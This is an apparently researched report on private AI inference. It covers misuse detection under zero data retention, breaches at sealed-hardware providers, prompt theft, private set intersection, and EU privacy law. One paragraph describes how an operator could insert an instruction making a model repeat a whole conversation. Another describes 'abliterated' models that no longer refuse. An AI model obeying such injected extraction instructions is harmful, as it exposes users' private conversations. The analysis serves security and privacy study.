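Neither design hides prompts from the provider's software. DeepLearning.AI's article makes the clearest version of this criticism when it distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot. A program has to read a month of prompts to find a pattern in them, wherever they are stored. The customer's encryption key protects the stored copy from a thief who steals the disk, but not from a program that the customer has allowed to decrypt it.

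Where the program runs therefore matters. Anthropic's announcement says that Anthropic operates the detection but doesn't say on whose machines. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, wrote of automated systems "we provide to you", which could mean software inside the customer's account. But the announcement also warns customers about charges for data that leaves their storage, which suggests that at least some of it is sent elsewhere for analysis. OpenAI's newsletter mentions "our systems" without saying where they are.

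If the software runs in the customer's account, the customer can in principle block every outgoing connection except the one for alerts. If the data goes to the provider, the customer depends on the provider to delete it afterwards. The customer's own access log might show that a program read four million records overnight, but not what the program did with them.

The provider also decides what the software looks for. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, written in August, neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for calling something a cyberattack or unsafe, or published an independent audit of its design. The provider could extend the rules to other subjects, as it could with an encrypted filter that reports its verdicts, and an alert that contains only a category would not reveal the change. Customers therefore need a way to find out when the rules change.

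Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks PSP is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part. He told CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that security teams have worked with indirect indicators for a generation. But a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information. He thinks the companies differ over how much original text an investigation needs in addition to the signals: OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, whereas Anthropic's 30-day rule kept enough content to investigate.

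### Customers who review their own alerts

EFS treats the customer mainly as a victim. The threats in Anthropic's announcement include thieves who use a company's login details and AI agents that act destructively on their own. In such cases the customer is often best placed to investigate. A bank can quickly tell which of the 500 accounts in the earlier example belong to its own security testers, while Anthropic would have to ask. Anthropic also points out that many regulated companies are allowed to show privileged legal material or drug-safety reports only to people they have cleared.

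The arrangement works badly if the customer itself is at fault. Suppose the letters to pensioners come from a marketing firm whose managers know what they are doing. The software detects the pattern and sends an alert to the same managers, who delete it. In its announcement, Anthropic says that customers' staff take over once they receive a flag, and doesn't mention any signal that would also reach Anthropic. Its filters for single requests would still apply, but it introduced retention because it thought these filters were not enough.

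PSP handles this case better, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert whether or not the customer cooperates. It can then suspend the firm, but it has to decide without seeing the letters. An innocent firm that writes fraud-awareness leaflets might receive the same label and would have to disclose its prompts to clear its name, though a guilty firm could also disclose a selection of harmless prompts.

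A customer who controls the stored records can delete or edit them before anyone asks for them, which makes selective disclosure easier. A digest of each prompt and answer, like the one in the hidden audits, would let the provider check later that the records had not changed. Neither company mentions such a safeguard in its announcement.

Software that examines each customer's storage separately can miss misuse spread across several customers. For example, a spy who has stolen login details from three companies can send a third of the requests through each, leaving only part of the pattern in each company's storage. Both AI companies say that they want to detect activity across accounts, but they do not say in their announcements whether this includes accounts of different customers. OpenAI could at least compare the alerts it receives, but only if each third of the attack is suspicious enough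 to trigger one.

Selecting customers reduces these risks. Submitting Anthropic's request form for EFS doesn't guarantee access, and the companies Anthropic consulted include the largest American banks, which have little reason to run scams. But Anthropic also wants to support products that other companies build on Claude and sell to their own clients. Those resellers would then receive the alerts, and they may know little more than Anthropic does about the people writing the prompts.

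According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), customers must now also provide the staff to review alerts. A large bank has a security team for this, but a small clinic may let alerts accumulate, so that nobody acts on the misuse the system detects.

When the customer stores the prompts, the people who write them can have less privacy. An employee who asks Claude about a medical condition during a lunch break may prefer that the question be stored by a distant AI company rather than by an employer who can search a month of conversations by name. Employers can often log this traffic anyway, but EFS gives them another reason to. Someone whose loan application or medical record appears in a prompt has no say in where it is stored.

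Either design helps an outside investigator more than plain ZDR does, since under plain ZDR no record may exist anywhere. A banking regulator could ask the bank for its stored prompts without going through the AI company. It is less clear whether someone suing the AI company could obtain those records, and according to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither company has addressed the question.

### How far the new systems have got

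Anthropic intended to make EFS broadly available in autumn 2026, but its page *Covered Models* (2026), which lists models up to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 9), still describes a phased rollout. For now, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal business applications. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else.

This temporary exception somewhat weakens Anthropic's position. In August it called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, yet some customers now use its best generally available model without retention. Anthropic can reply that it chooses these customers, that its real-time filters and enforcement still apply, and that it may withdraw the exception if someone misuses it. These precautions are reasonable, but most were also possible in June.

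OpenAI has moved from a preview to a documented product, "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", which it offers to customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links to the published version.

The same documentation describes a less private option, "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing". OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after notifying them in writing. It then keeps those customers' prompts and answers in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no human reviews the logs unless the law requires it. The August preview included a promise that customers would control the encryption keys, but the summary of this option doesn't specify who controls them.

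OpenAI and Anthropic now differ much less on retention than they did in August, when journalists presented them as having reached opposite conclusions. Both now offer customer-controlled storage with automated scanning, and both reserve the power to require retention. The main remaining differences are that OpenAI says it receives a limited signal when its software finds something, and that Anthropic still requires retention by default for its most capable models. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate for the scanning software, so customers cannot tell how many false alerts to expect or how many attacks the software misses.

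Sealed hardware could resolve some of the doubts about that software. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a service that processes prompts inside a TEE with attestation. OpenAI sells it with PSP in a business package called Private Intelligence. The service is still in alpha, with no general release date, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* that OpenAI has not published prices.

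Miller explains that some providers already offer attestation as evidence that they honor zero data retention (ZDR), because customers can check that the attested code doesn't store prompts. If the company turns on the hardware's protections, attestation could also identify the scanning software, much as Jin and colleagues used it to identify a filter.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the abstract of *Improving Safety with Privacy* that this infrastructure can support strong safety checks without routine human access to data. He also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. Updates are difficult because OpenAI will want to change its detection software within hours when a new type of attack appears, but each change gives the software a new fingerprint. Customers must then either accept the new version without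 examining it or wait for a review while the attack continues.

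## Incidents and inspections at services that run models in sealed hardware

A software fingerprint protects customers only if someone outside the company has examined the program it identifies. Services that run models in a trusted execution environment (TEE) differ widely in how much they let outsiders examine. In November 2026, break-ins at two of these services, Phala and NEAR AI, tested both the hardware and the inspectors. These cases did not involve homomorphic encryption.

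### How outsiders can check what is running

Phala and NEAR AI sell inference on open models. Miller describes how such companies let outsiders check their software:

1. The company publishes the source code of the programs that handle prompts.
2. It also publishes the fingerprint of each finished program. Ideally, anyone can build the same program from the code and get the same fingerprint.
3. The client checks that the attestation contains a published fingerprint before it sends a prompt.
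4. Public logs keep old attestations and code changes, so an auditor can check later what ran on a particular day.

If outsiders can't build the program, the fingerprint identifies something they can't read. Google's cloud, which rents TEEs to other companies, has this problem with its firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Google builds an internal version with proprietary tools, so nobody else can reproduce it from public code.

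Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple described on its security blog in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, and Apple promises to publish the software image of every version it uses. Each image's fingerprint goes into a public log that Apple can add to but not secretly edit, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server whose software fingerprint is missing from the log. Apple would therefore have to list even a version it used only briefly, or devices would not send it data. Researchers can run the software on their own Macs, and Apple pays up to a million dollars for reports of serious flaws. Apple has published source code for only some of the components, so researchers have to analyse the rest in compiled form, which is slower.

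Apple also requires that an attacker should have to attack the whole system to get a chosen user's data. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and single-use credentials show that a request comes from a valid user without identifying the user. The system therefore chooses servers without information about who sent the request.

Suppose an attacker controls 5 of 1,000 servers, and one randomly chosen server reads each request. The attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of seeing any particular request. If the target sends 100 requests, the chance of seeing at least one is

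1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The attacker might receive some of the target's requests by chance, but would also collect 0.5 percent of everyone else's, which makes the attack harder to hide. To be sure of seeing everything the target sends, the attacker would need to control all 1,000 servers.

The same design makes misuse harder to investigate. Apple's servers are meant to delete each request after answering it, and Apple cannot link two requests from one person. If the fraudster from earlier asked for 200 letters to pensioners one at a time, the requests would appear to come from 200 different users. Apple could still limit how many credentials each device receives, or put a filter inside the sealed software. But it could not suspend someone for a pattern of requests, as OpenAI and Anthropic want to do.

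Meta let Trail of Bits audit its private inference service for WhatsApp. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. In one, the system took its fingerprint at start-up before loading some settings, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting to load hostile code while clients still saw the correct fingerprint. An outsider with only the fingerprint could not have found this flaw. The auditors also describe how such flaws were fixed.

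Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) includes an optional requirement that users of a service running models in sealed hardware be able to verify how it handles their data. They should be able to confirm that the program is the real inference system and trace their data through it to check that the data isn't saved, copied or logged in a way that allows later access. Otherwise, users have to trust the model's owner as well as the company that runs the machines.

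A record of prompts kept for abuse monitoring would fail this test, as would the 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced a year later. A filter inside the TEE that stores nothing would pass, but it could connect requests made on different days only if the customer kept the records, as in OpenAI's design.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Inspecting code shows how a service should behave, but HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested what actually happens to prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake login details for Amazon's cloud. Because these appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used the link or login details must have read that prompt or received them from someone who had.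 Most AI services don't use trusted execution environments (TEEs), so the campaign mainly tested ordinary providers, including their promises of zero data retention.

At least three providers had been breached, and none knew until researchers told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the researchers planted a couple of hundred keys during a few short periods in late October, and the thief took every request they sent in those periods, including requests that the provider rejected before a model processed them. The thief was therefore probably copying traffic where it entered the provider's system. The thief tried some of the stolen keys within hours.

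In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR setting. Even if a provider stores nothing, as promised, an attacker can copy prompts as they arrive. A TEE is designed to prevent this by ending the encrypted channel inside the sealed area, so an attacker who copies requests before they reach it gets only ciphertext.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for inference, sellers attracted customers with the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected the prompts. One seller, on a home connection in France, entered stolen passwords by hand. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". Someone posted another link in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent it,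 and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The researchers had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

Security monitoring can break a privacy promise. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a 24 November notice from the AI company MiniMax, whose monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them. Some of the affected requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax said it had found no sign that other content reached third parties, and it switched the mechanism off on the affected routes. A company that scans prompts for threats therefore has to check that the scanner also follows the customer's settings.

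Planted secrets are good evidence of theft but poor evidence of safety. Suppose a thief copies 1 percent of a provider's requests and tries half of the keys found in them. Each planted key then has a 0.5 percent chance of being used. If researchers plant 200 keys, the chance that they detect nothing is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A thief who collects business plans and never touches login details would escape entirely. The three breaches are therefore a minimum.

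OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the ZDR label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter included some endpoints only as a precaution, so the 125 is not a count of broken promises. It requires evidence from providers before it restores the label, and it is adapting Moore's method to repeat the tests. It found no breach of its own systems.

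OpenRouter did not name the three providers. Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of them, and that OpenRouter's traffic to Phala fell from 40–75 billion tokens a day to zero after 11 November.

### How the break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI happened

Phala runs only TEE inference, so its customers should have been safe from the kind of theft that Moore found. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE wasn't protecting it. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which customers' traffic passed through software left in this mode. Miller links to a detailed report by Phala and concludes that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

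Phala had suffered a different attack a few months earlier. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says that a flaw in the company's management interface let an attacker change some customers' sealed machines. The attacker added a script that may have read passwords and other secrets after the machines had decrypted them. Phala dates the first confirmed change to 22:26 on 31 May. A customer reported something odd at 14:47 the next day, more than 16 hours later, before Phala's monitoring had detected anything. Phala fixed the flaw within an hour of that report.

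An attacker got inside NEAR AI's TEE while it was switched on. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program the company uses to run models. The flaw let the attacker run code on one inference server. On 8 November, the attacker could have watched customers' requests while that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. NEAR AI states that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software inside the TEE.

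Miller gives a fuller explanation, based partly on the company's public configuration files. SGLang has a control function for updating a model's weights, which can run incoming data as code. A password should protect this function, but NEAR AI never set one. Another program in front of it, the proxy, should still have kept outsiders from reaching it, but a flaw in the proxy let the attacker's request through. NEAR AI confirmed the SGLang flaw in its report but mentioned neither the password nor the proxy, so publishing the files helped outsiders establish more than the company had told them.

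A client who checked the attestation during the attack would presumably have seen nothing wrong, because the hardware measures software at startup and the attacker's code arrived later, through a program that NEAR AI had approved. Continuous measurement might catch some such attacks, but a program that legitimately accepts new instructions is hard to distinguish from one that has accepted hostile ones.

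The attacker retrieved stored chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users from an internal system behind a discontinued chat service, though NEAR AI found no indication that anyone had opened stored conversations there. On the sealed server, the only known exposure was of requests that passed through it on one day. This is some evidence that storing little data reduces the damage from a break-in, even when the seal fails.

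### What volunteer inspectors found and missed

Companies that sell inspection as a feature depend on people to inspect their systems. Miller knows of only one professional audit of these providers' software, a 2025 audit by the firm zkSecurity of dstack, a software layer that both Phala and NEAR AI use. He knows of no reward programme for people who find flaws in the providers' software. Volunteers and small companies with an interest in the result do most of the inspecting.

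One of these companies, teemoon, makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July. It came close to preventing the November attack. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy stood between those functions and the outside world. They did not notice that one function could run code or that the proxy had a security flaw. NEAR AI could still have acted on the August warning, since a password would have blocked that route even if nobody knew how to exploit it.

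Volunteers also missed a flaw at Venice, a company that resells private inference. Venice advertises end-to-end encryption, which means only the user and the sealed machine (the TEE) should be able to read a conversation. The user's software encrypts the prompt for the TEE and supplies a public key with which the TEE should encrypt its answer. But the software sends this key outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request. An insider could therefore replace the user's key with their own, read the answer, and encrypt it again for the user without the user noticing.

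A researcher who writes as KTibow reported this flaw in November and also warned that Venice or Phala could read a whole conversation by inserting an instruction to repeat everything said so far. There is no report that anyone did this. Unlike Apple's system, this design has a server in the middle that can treat one customer's requests differently, which someone spying on a particular person would need to do.

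Four volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code since March and missed the problem. If each had independently had an even chance of spotting it, all four would have missed it only about 6 percent of the time. The flaw may have been hard to see, but the reviewers may also have missed it because they were all looking for ways the host could change the sealed software without the attestation revealing it. Venice's flaw requires no such change, because the TEE can run exactly the approved code and still encrypt the answer for the wrong person.

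Attestation proves which code started on a particular kind of chip. People have to judge whether that code is safe, and the record so far suggests that part-time reviewers find some serious flaws and miss others. Attestation also cannot prove that a client is using the service lawfully, because it contains nothing about the client's purpose. A TEE produces the same fingerprint whether it is used to write a birthday letter or a fraudulent one.

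### Why the incidents do not measure misuse

In all these break-ins, someone read information that should have stayed hidden. They show that privacy guarantees fail in practice, and that sealed hardware can fail because of an unused setting or an ordinary software flaw. They don't show how often clients use the secrecy of sealed hardware to commit fraud or prepare attacks.

They don't show that TEE providers are less secure than others either. Miller estimates that TEE providers handle 0.5 percent or less of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, yet they apparently accounted for one of the three removals. One case is too few to estimate a failure rate, even though that share is disproportionately high. Moore's researchers also chose which services to test and how often, so the providers they caught are not a random sample.

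A sealed service that follows its own rules does not keep prompts, so no one can go back through them to count misuse. The attacker who could see NEAR AI's traffic has not published a survey of it. Researchers could pose as fraudsters and send harmful requests to each service to measure how many the filters let through, but this would not show how many real fraudsters use the services.

There is some indirect evidence about the opportunity for misuse. In autumn 2026 NEAR AI began offering "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests, for cybersecurity work. It opened them to every account and said that it enforced limits elsewhere. Security teams have good reasons to want such models, since an ordinary one may refuse to help them test their own systems. But in the experiments with encrypted filters, most of the protection came from the model's own refusals,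 which an abliterated model lacks. If the client also uses confidential inference, the remaining protection has to come from account checks, volume limits or filters inside the TEE.

### The dispute over private messages

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), object to relying on TEEs when messaging apps add AI features. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp promise that only the participants can read a conversation, and end-to-end encryption helps give a mathematical guarantee that the company cannot. No encryption can control what happens after a message reaches a phone, and AI features make the limits of that promise even less clear. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about features that run entirely on the phone. But features that need a larger model must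 send messages to a company's server, and the writers question whether a TEE really solves that problem.

In ordinary encrypted messaging, the company's server never has the key. A TEE holds readable messages on the company's premises, and their secrecy depends on a chip and all the software inside the TEE. The break-in at NEAR AI and the audit of WhatsApp's service both support concerns about this dependence. If one person asks an AI to summarise a group chat, everyone's messages go to the server, including those of people who have never used the feature.

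Sealed hardware is also vulnerable to physical attacks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, in which an attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attacker must also control the operating system, but the procedure takes about three minutes and defeats protections from all three major chipmakers. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reports another attack of this type, which feeds old encrypted data back to the processor.

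Defenders of TEEs reply that such attacks require physical access to the machine, but Schneier on Security says secure enclaves are supposed to withstand attackers who have that access. This objection is especially serious for messaging, because the company or host that users are trying to keep out has the easiest physical access.

Some TEE companies want to prove where their machines are located. After an attack on the current type of memory, Phala told customers that their work remained secure and that they didn't need to do anything. It promoted Proof-of-Cloud, a scheme for showing that a TEE belongs to a known cloud operator and isn't on an attacker's premises. The scheme fills a gap, since *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Google Cloud's attestations for the main Intel and AMD technologies carried no real endorsement from Google as operator.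 But proof of location only narrows down who could open the machine. Users still have to trust the data centre's staff, and the proof would not have revealed Phala's bypass mode.

Miller argues more modestly that a TEE would have stopped the theft at Phala if the company had used one. This is a good argument for adding TEEs to chatbots that already run on readable servers, where thieves were copying whole prompts, but a weaker one for sending a TEE private messages that no server could read if the AI feature didn't exist.

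## Cases of encrypted data used to profile people

The supermarket and the life insurer in the earlier example could identify their shared customers without showing each other their records. The usual tool for this is *private set intersection* (PSI), a form of secure multi-party computation (MPC) that finds the entries two lists have in common. PSI relies on cryptography and needs no sealed hardware.

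### How two companies join their lists

Suppose an advertising firm knows that a, b, c and d saw an advertisement. A shop knows that b spent $40, d spent $25 and e spent $90. The two want to find out how much the viewers spent. One common protocol has four steps:

1. Both companies convert each customer's email address into a number, using the same public formula.
2. The advertising firm raises its numbers to a secret power, shuffles them and sends them to the shop. The shop raises them to a secret power of its own, shuffles them again and sends them back.
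3. The shop raises its own customers' numbers to its secret power and sends them over in random order. With each number it sends the amount spent, under homomorphic encryption (HE). The advertising firm then raises these numbers to its own secret power.
4. Anyone on both lists now has the same number on each. The advertising firm finds two matches, adds the two encrypted amounts and sends the sum to the shop, which decrypts it and reports $65.

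The numbers match because the order of the two powers makes no difference. If b's number is 2 and the secret powers are 3 and 7, then

2³ = 8 and 8⁷ = 89, while 2⁷ = 27 and 27³ = 89, modulo 101

The protocol reveals only that there were 2 matches and that they spent $65 in total. The advertising firm cannot tell which of its viewers bought something, because the shop shuffled the list. But with lists this short, the shop can work out who saw the advertisement. Of the amounts $40, $25 and $90, only $40 and $25 add up to $65, so b and d must have seen it.

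### Small groups, repeated queries and noise

If the advertising firm's list contains only b, the protocol reports one match and $40, which is b's spending. This happens even though every step has worked correctly and the encryption is intact. The companies could agree to release a total only if it covers at least 50 people. This minimum has to apply to the number of matches, not the length of the list, because the advertising firm could otherwise reach it by adding 49 invented addresses.

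A minimum list size doesn't help if the advertising firm can submit two lists. It can submit a, b, c and d and get a total of $65, then submit a, c and d and get $25. The difference of $40 is again b's spending, and the same subtraction works with lists of 10,000 names. Limiting the number of queries makes this harder, but two are enough, so the companies also need to make the totals less precise.

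They can do that by adding random noise. *Differential privacy* is a standard for how much noise to add. Take two data sets, X and Y, that differ by one customer. For any set S of possible answers, the process M that produces the noisy answer must satisfy

Pr[M(X) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Y) is in S]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, so no answer is more than 1.65 times as likely with b's purchase in the data as without it. In the standard method for totals, the average size of the noise equals the most that one customer can add to the total, divided by ε. If the shop counts at most $100 per customer, the average is $100 / 0.5 = $200. Noise of this size would hide a total of $65 but hardly affect a total of $300,000 from 10,000 customers.

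The number of queries still needs a limit. If the advertising firm asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers, the typical error would shrink from $200 to a little over $20. The values of ε add up over repeated queries, so the companies can set a maximum total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering once they reach it. A budget of 2 allows four queries with an ε of 0.5 each.

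*Synopsis* (Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds, a budget and noise in a system for journalists who study political messages on WhatsApp. People donate messages they send and receive. An AI model turns each message into 500 numbers that represent its meaning, and the servers keep these numbers under MPC. Journalists can ask how many messages resemble a given sentence, or whether the count exceeds a threshold, but they cannot read the messages. Precise counts use up the budget, while a precise threshold question does so only if the answer is yes. Journalists can also ask unlimited questions of a version of the data with noise added to every message, though its counts tend to be too high. In a test on 34,024 Hindi messages from public groups, queries took about 30 seconds, and the precise version was more than 94 percent accurate on benchmark tasks.

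The system's differential privacy protects one message at a time. For someone who sent 20 similar messages, the factor of 1.65 could grow to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that donors may hand over messages from people who never consented.

### Google and Mastercard

The best-known commercial case is an arrangement between Google and Mastercard that Bloomberg revealed in August 2018. BusinessTech reprinted the report as *Google and Mastercard cut a secret ad deal to track retail sales* (2018). Google had launched Store Sales Measurement in May 2017, which showed advertisers whether online advertisements led to sales in physical shops. If someone logged in to Google clicks on an advertisement for red lipstick, then buys one in a shop with her Mastercard within 30 days, her purchase counts towards a total that the advertiser sees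 under "Offline Revenue".

The evidence for different parts of the story varies in strength.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google had access, through partners, to about 70 percent of US credit and debit cards | Google's own announcement, which named no partners |
| Mastercard was a partner, after about four years of negotiations | Four anonymous people with knowledge of the deal, three of whom had worked on it |
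| Google paid Mastercard millions of dollars | Two anonymous people who had worked on the deal |
| Neither side could see the other's personal data | Google's statement, and the head of a nonprofit that Google had briefed and helps to fund |
| The two companies used PSI | Inference from the task |

Google and Mastercard declined to comment on the deal itself. Mastercard said it provided no individual transactions or personal data. Google said its "double-blind encryption technology" kept each side from viewing the other's personally identifiable information, but did not explain the method. According to *Google Purchase Tracking*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Google refused to release details while it was applying for a patent. A Google vice president said the method was modelled on CryptDB, an MIT system for querying an encrypted database. CryptDB is not a private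 set intersection (PSI) protocol, although Google might have combined ideas from both.

In *You Still See Me*, Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) treat the deal as an example of MPC and write that such methods let platforms learn what someone buys in person, when, and for how much. That claim goes further than the reporting on the deal. Advertisers received totals and percentages, and there is no public evidence that Google could look up one cardholder's purchases. No one reported that an AI model ran on the encrypted data, so as far as is known the deal involved joining data sets, not private inference.

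The deal had commercial value. One advertising agency calculated that a client's return on each dollar of Google advertising rose from $5.70 to $10.60 with the new data. Some or all of this increase may come from counting shop sales that were previously invisible, rather than from people buying more.

The stronger complaint is that the companies never told the public about the arrangement. Google users could opt out through a setting called "Web and App Activity", but someone who had never heard of the deal had little reason to look there, and several people inside Google objected that there was no more obvious way to opt out. EPIC had already complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in July 2017, partly because Google would not name its partners, an objection that strong encryption would not have resolved.

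### Looking someone up without naming them

Encryption can also hide which person a query is about. Suppose a police investigator wants to know whether a bank has a customer called Maria Lopez. An ordinary request tells the bank that the police are interested in her. An employee might warn her, or the bank might close her account even though she has done nothing wrong. With private information retrieval, which also hides an auditor's choice of questions, the investigator gets the answer without the bank learning her name.

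The bank can then no longer notice abuse. If the investigator makes 500 queries in a month and one of them concerns a former girlfriend, an auditor could find her name in a readable log and ask which case it belonged to, but a log of encrypted queries would contain only 500 ciphertexts that look alike. The bank also couldn't tell Maria Lopez whether anyone had looked her up. Only the investigator's side would know the names, so someone independent would have to check them there, or the system would have to reject any name that a court had not approved.

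This example is hypothetical. Yew and colleagues mention proposals, including one from Visa, to detect financial fraud with PSI and MPC. Those proposals would involve training a model on data from several sources rather than asking a bank about a named person.

### The argument that encryption takes profiling outside the law

Yew and colleagues assume that the cryptography works as intended and argue that companies can use it to profile people without triggering privacy law. Most privacy laws impose duties on those who handle *personal data* (roughly, data about an identifiable person). A company that never holds readable records can therefore argue that it has no such duties. The paper's argument covers three stages of building and using an AI system.

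Companies keep their records apart partly because they fear exposing customers' details and are reluctant to give a valuable list to another company. PSI removes both reasons. Someone can then link an advertisement to a payment, or a visit to the doctor to a person's diet. Yew and colleagues report that the head of Meta's private computation team cited increased regulation as a reason for the company's interest in such tools.

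When companies train or run a model, encryption can make it unclear who is responsible. Under homomorphic encryption (HE), a cloud company computes only on ciphertexts and may say it has never handled anyone's data. In *federated learning*, a related technique, users' devices do part of the training and send only updates to the company. Yew and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michael Veale, who argued in 2023 that users might become legally responsible for processing data on their own devices.

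Companies can use the finished model to infer things about people whose data were never in the training set. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models inferred from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" that the writer probably lived in Melbourne. Methods that protect each person in the training data can't prevent this, because the model has learned a general pattern. An insurer could learn from anonymous records that people who buy certain foods tend to fall ill, then raise the premium of someone who buys those foods but was not in the records.

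Of the three stages, only the application stage is about inference in the strict sense, and nothing in the "hook turn" experiment was encrypted. The whole argument rests on legal reasoning and examples, and Yew and colleagues don't measure how often companies use encryption to avoid the law. According to a 2022 review they quote, most uses of MPC so far had involved data that privacy law did not protect, which suggests that few companies had yet tried to use MPC to take protected data outside the law.

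### When encrypted data count as personal data

The argument depends heavily on how a law defines personal data. Some American laws define it narrowly. Yew and colleagues note that the US Video Privacy Protection Act covers information that identifies a person, and that California lets people sue over a data breach if the data were not encrypted or redacted. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers data about anyone who *can be* identified, including by combining sources.

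The EU's highest court clarified this definition in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

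Two findings in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) matter for encrypted data. The first is that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone from them. The second is that the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them at the time of collection. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) knew who had written the comments it collected, so it had to tell them that Deloitte was a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court sent the case back to a lower court for a new decision.

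The ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR uses the same definitions of both terms. The case did not involve HE or MPC, but the court's reasoning would make an arrangement like Google's hard to keep secret in the EU. A card company knows its customers' names when it collects their data, so it could not avoid telling them about a recipient just because the recipient sees only ciphertexts.

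The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, goes into more detail in draft guidelines. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) count a person as indirectly identifiable if a company is reasonably likely to get someone else to decrypt the data. The chance of identification need not be zero for data to be anonymous, but it has to be insignificant in practice. The guidelines also explain that a company working on another's behalf has to adopt the other's perspective. Applied to the examples used so far, they would probably give these results:

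| Party and data | Personal data for that party? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that encrypts a loan application and keeps the key | Yes | It can read the application |
| Scoring company that works on the ciphertext for the bank | Yes | The bank's perspective applies |
| Independent company that receives ciphertexts for its own purposes and has no realistic way to decrypt them | Probably not | It cannot identify anyone |
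| Advertising firm that recognises visitors by a code and chooses advertisements for them | Yes | It can treat one person differently from others, even without a name |
| Shop that receives a total for 10,000 customers | Probably not | The total reveals very little about any one of them |
| Advertising firm that submits only b and receives $40 | Yes | The total describes b |

The second row weakens the claim that nobody is responsible when a cloud company computes under HE. The EDPB also cites an earlier ruling that a party which decides why and how to process personal data can share legal responsibility without access to the data. Two companies that jointly design a PSI protocol would find it hard to deny responsibility on the grounds that neither can read the other's list.

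Yew and colleagues' argument is considerably weaker in the EU than in the United States at the collecting and computing stages. The third row remains a gap, though a company would have to show that nobody was likely to help it decrypt the data. The argument is stronger at the application stage. The GDPR applies when an insurer scores an identifiable customer, but it has far fewer rules about the anonymous data from which the insurer learned the pattern. Yew and colleagues therefore propose a duty towards everyone a system affects, whether or not their data were used to build it.

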